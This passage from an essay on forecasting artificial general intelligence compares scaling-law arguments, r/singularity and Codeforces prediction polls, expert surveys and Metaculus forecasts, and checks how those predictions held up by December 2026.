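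A third commenter argued that a model trained to match human writing gets no reward for being right where people are wrong, so superhuman ability would need a goal that does not depend on human opinion, such as winning at Go. The reply was that the training text includes mathematics and physics, and a model that predicted this text well enough would have to learn the structure behind it. Scientific text does contain more than opinion, but a model learning to predict a flawed proof is still rewarded for reproducing the flaw.

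Cost was a more immediate obstacle. A commenter estimated that training GPT-3 had cost about $4 million. Without better algorithms, a model 100 times larger would cost $400 million, or 40% of the $1 billion that OpenAI had received in investment.

### Scaling compared with Kurzweil's route

Like Kurzweil's forecast, the scaling argument relies on computation continuing to get cheaper. But it does not require anyone to reverse engineer the brain first, because the network learns its methods by training on text. This removes the weakest step in his forecast, though it is also uncertain whether predicting text well leads to general intelligence.

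The two approaches share some history. Branwen relied on Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who in 1998 compared computers with brains much as Kurzweil did and expected affordable machines to rival humans in the 2020s. A reader of Kurzweil could therefore accept scaling without giving up Kurzweil's dates, though scaling does not involve his idea that people will merge with their machines. DeepMind's approach, as Branwen describes it, was closer to Kurzweil's because it took inspiration from neuroscience.

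Branwen made a rough forecast from the curve. If GPT-3's loss was twice a human's, matching a human would take about 2.2 million times as much computation as GPT-3. The largest training runs would reach that level by 2027 if their computation kept doubling every 3.4 months, which Branwen noted most people did not expect. If spending stayed within about $1 billion and the cost of computation halved every 16 months, it would take until 2038. Kurzweil's date of 2029 lies between the two. The forecast depends heavily on the human loss, which is a guess. Raising it from 0.86 to 1.0 cuts the computation needed to about 95,000 times GPT-3's and moves the later date from 2038 to 2032.

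Developers have since changed how they scale. Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most additional computation on larger models, making them five times larger but using only twice as much data for every tenfold increase in computation. By 2022, Branwen expected parameter counts for GPT-3-type models to stop rising, because DeepMind's newer Chinchilla scaling laws implied that existing models had too little training for their size.

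Better algorithms have also mattered more than the simplest version of the hypothesis suggests. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains in capability. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 percent of overall progress to algorithms. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for other models. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering and learn partly by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, much as the commenter who mentioned Go had suggested.

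Developers did not reach today's systems just by making GPT-3 larger. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and many of the better algorithms get more out of it.

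## The yearly threads predicting AGI

In a yearly thread, members of r/singularity predicted when AGI would arrive, when ASI (artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human in nearly every field) would follow, and when the singularity would take place. The series probably began around the start of 2017. The original answers are hard to recover, so it is unclear what dates members predicted in the threads up to 2021, or whether their predictions moved earlier after GPT-3.

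The format is easier to document because it spread. In 2022 armandillo, a user of the programming-contest site Codeforces, asked people there the same three questions and credited "reddit's singularity predictions" for the idea. armandillo welcomed explanations but also accepted bare numbers from people who had only a gut feeling. The poll offered nine answers, from "2022-2025" to "2100+" and "Never". Four of the nine fell before 2040, which an unsure voter could easily take to mean that early dates were normal.

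armandillo answered first, with weak AGI in 2023 or 2024, "mostly ASI" in 2027 and the singularity in 2030. The earliest date relied on a generous definition. The weak AGI would make a very large number of computer tasks ten times faster, but armandillo did not expect it to pass a Turing test with judges who were trying to catch it out.

Another user objected that being clever, or even expert in another field, does not make someone good at forecasting AI, and that predictions which ignored scaling laws "might as well be noise". The user compared the poll to asking clever people about nuclear bombs in 1935, but added that the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Asking only experts would therefore not have solved the problem. armandillo replied that the poll was meant for the fun of checking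 years later whether the programmers had come closer than Reddit, not for accuracy.

### What researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016 about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each researcher gave three points on a probability curve. Grace and colleagues fitted a full curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average gave a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within nine years (by 2025) and a 50 percent chance within 45 years (by 2061).

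A single-year prediction doesn't show how likely a member thought AGI was by different dates. A member who wrote 2045 might have meant that AGI had an even chance of arriving by then, or that it almost certainly would have.

The survey also showed how much the answers depend on wording. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That should happen no later than machines being able to do every task, but the 50 percent date was 122 years away, in 2138. Smaller changes in wording also mattered. Some researchers named the year by which the chance would reach a given level, while others gave the chance by a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the survey's regression implies that people who named years expected the machines about 29 percent sooner. The forum's threads also asked for years,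 so their format alone may have led to earlier predictions.

The researchers were much more cautious than armandillo, who allowed three or four years between AGI and ASI. Their median estimate was a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

### Who answers, and what they have already read

The choice of respondents can move a forecast by decades. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked when machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 50% chance was around 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) used the same definition a few years later. Its AI experts said 2061 and its roboticists 2065, even though recent advances in deep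 learning might have been expected to bring the date forward.

Walsh had suspected Müller and Bostrom's earlier sample leaned towards optimists. Only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI experts by their measure, and he thought researchers who did not specialise in AGI would be more cautious. He also surveyed non-experts, whose median forecast was 2039 according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

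Both comparisons suggest that r/singularity's dates would tend to be early. Its members had chosen to join a forum about the singularity, probably few were AI researchers, and those with strong views had the most reason to reply. Grace and colleagues tried to limit such self-selection by leaving the survey's subject out of their invitation. Only 21 percent of the researchers they contacted responded, and those who did had fewer citations and less time in the field than those who did not. But neither seniority nor citations predicted a researcher's dates, so these differences probably had little effect on the results.

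People who post in a thread can read the earlier answers first, and replies influenced by those answers contain less independent information than the same number of confidential survey forms. In 2020, for example, LessWrong users posted probability curves for human-level AGI. One user described a quick estimate as mostly influenced by the "outside view" (reasoning from how similar cases turned out) and by other commenters. A vote-weighted combination of the curves had a median of June 2047.

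In one of those forecasts, the contributor gave scaling a 3/4 chance of producing human-level language, then a 2/3 chance of adding vision and a 1/2 chance of adding action. Multiplied together, these give a 1/4 chance of reaching AGI with existing methods, probably around 2029. The contributor assigned the remaining 3/4 to breakthroughs that could come at any time, most likely this century.

| Made in | Forecasters | What machines must do | Even odds by |
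|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues' respondents | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues' respondents | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| 2017 | Walsh's AI experts | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| 2017 | Walsh's non-experts | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2039 |
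| 2020 | LessWrong users | Human-level AGI, with no single definition | 2047 |

Except for the question about occupations, differences in definition explain little of the variation in predicted dates. Grace and colleagues set a much harder test than Walsh did, but the AI researchers in both surveys gave the same date. Walsh's experts and non-experts answered the same question, yet their dates differed by 22 years.

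### Whether GPT-3 moved the dates

Experts' forecasts for human-level AI changed little in the years before GPT-3. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reported a late 2019 survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016.

In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a website where users forecast events and earn points for accuracy. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the system must pass the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. It must also pass a Turing test and explain its choices. A harder question about general AI requires a system to give expert-level answers on any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego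 set.

The forecast for weak AGI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. According to Alexander, users then added back about 15 years "for approximately no reason". The forecast dropped steeply around April 2022, when Google published PaLM, a larger language model whose results confirmed that the scaling laws still held. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a LessWrong post from March 2023, includes a graph of the harder question. One commenter saw the forecasts drift to later dates throughout 2021 and then fall sharply. Another thought the data were too noisy to tell which month the fall began.

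GPT-3 changed some people's timelines, but much of the change did not last. If r/singularity's members behaved in the same way, they would have posted in the thread at the end of 2020 when they were near their most optimistic, and in the next one after they had second thoughts. If the threads are recovered, identifying a trend would require comparing several years of them, not just two.

Even a forecast built on an explicit model changed within two years. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated 2052 as the year when somebody could afford to train a system with as much computing power as a human brain. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040. According to Alexander, more than a quarter of her reasoning for the change was that GPT models were more impressive than she had expected.

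### Predictions for 2023

In November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, r/singularity had a thread of predictions for 2023. The original poster hoped for mind uploading, one of the oldest transhumanist goals, while commenters argued over whether scale was all that AI still needed. So at least some members were still interested in transhumanism after the scaling argument had reached the forum, though one thread can't show how common either interest was.

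Forecasters still consider mind uploading unlikely. In a 2026 listing, Metaculus users gave it a 0.5 percent chance of happening before AGI and a 4.5 percent chance of happening by five years after AGI.

### Checking the forecasts in December 2026

The 2016 survey included specific tasks, which makes its forecasts easier to check than a date for AGI. One task was to routinely devise and prove new theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, without human help. The researchers' median forecast was 43.4 years, or 2059. Alexander lists it as 2066, apparently because he used only one version of the question. When Katja Grace repeated the survey in 2022, the answer was 2037.

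Over six years, the forecast had moved at least 22 years earlier. In Alexander's comparison, the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a difficult contest for young mathematicians, also moved, from 2051 to 2027. At least one of the two surveys must have been far off about mathematics.

The researchers seemed to do better on easier milestones, at least at first. In 2023, Alexander graded the 2016 survey, finding that six milestones came sooner than predicted and six came later or were overdue. One overdue milestone was beating the best human players at Angry Birds, which the researchers had expected within three years.

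The 2022 survey suggests that this balance was partly luck. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers expected AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had reached that level in 2019. Three months after the survey closed, ChatGPT passed five milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Alexander suspects that people partly choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date slipped by three years.

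Scoring a date for AGI is much harder. armandillo's forecast of weak AGI in 2023 or 2024 looks right by the standard in Matuschak's notes, which describe GPT-4, released in 2023, as "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it matched or beat a typical well-educated teenager at most short intellectual tasks. Matuschak also acknowledges that Metaculus sets a stricter test, which requires a single system integrated enough to explain its own answers or report on its progress in a game. Separate programs that each pass one part do not count.

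By that test, weak AGI has not yet arrived, and several forecast dates for it have passed. The Decoder once reported a Metaculus date of January 2026. The LessWrong post from March 2023 also fitted a straight line to Metaculus forecasts for the harder question, which had been moving earlier by 5.5 years per year. It found that the forecast date would match the current date in October 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts since 2022 gave October 31, 2023, but no such system had appeared by either date.

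In late October 2025, Metaculus' forecast dates were October 2027 for weak AGI and June 2033 for general AI. The dates in the 2026 listing were September 2027 and November 2030, and the forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* has since moved to April 2030.

The listing also put superintelligence 28 months after weak AGI, around January 2030, which is ten months before its date for general AI. Different groups of users answered the three questions, so the medians need not be consistent. The forum's format has an advantage here because each member gave all three dates and could put them in order. But members did not have to define AGI, and nobody scored their answers. jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series on LessWrong, does check which dated predictions about AI in general came true.
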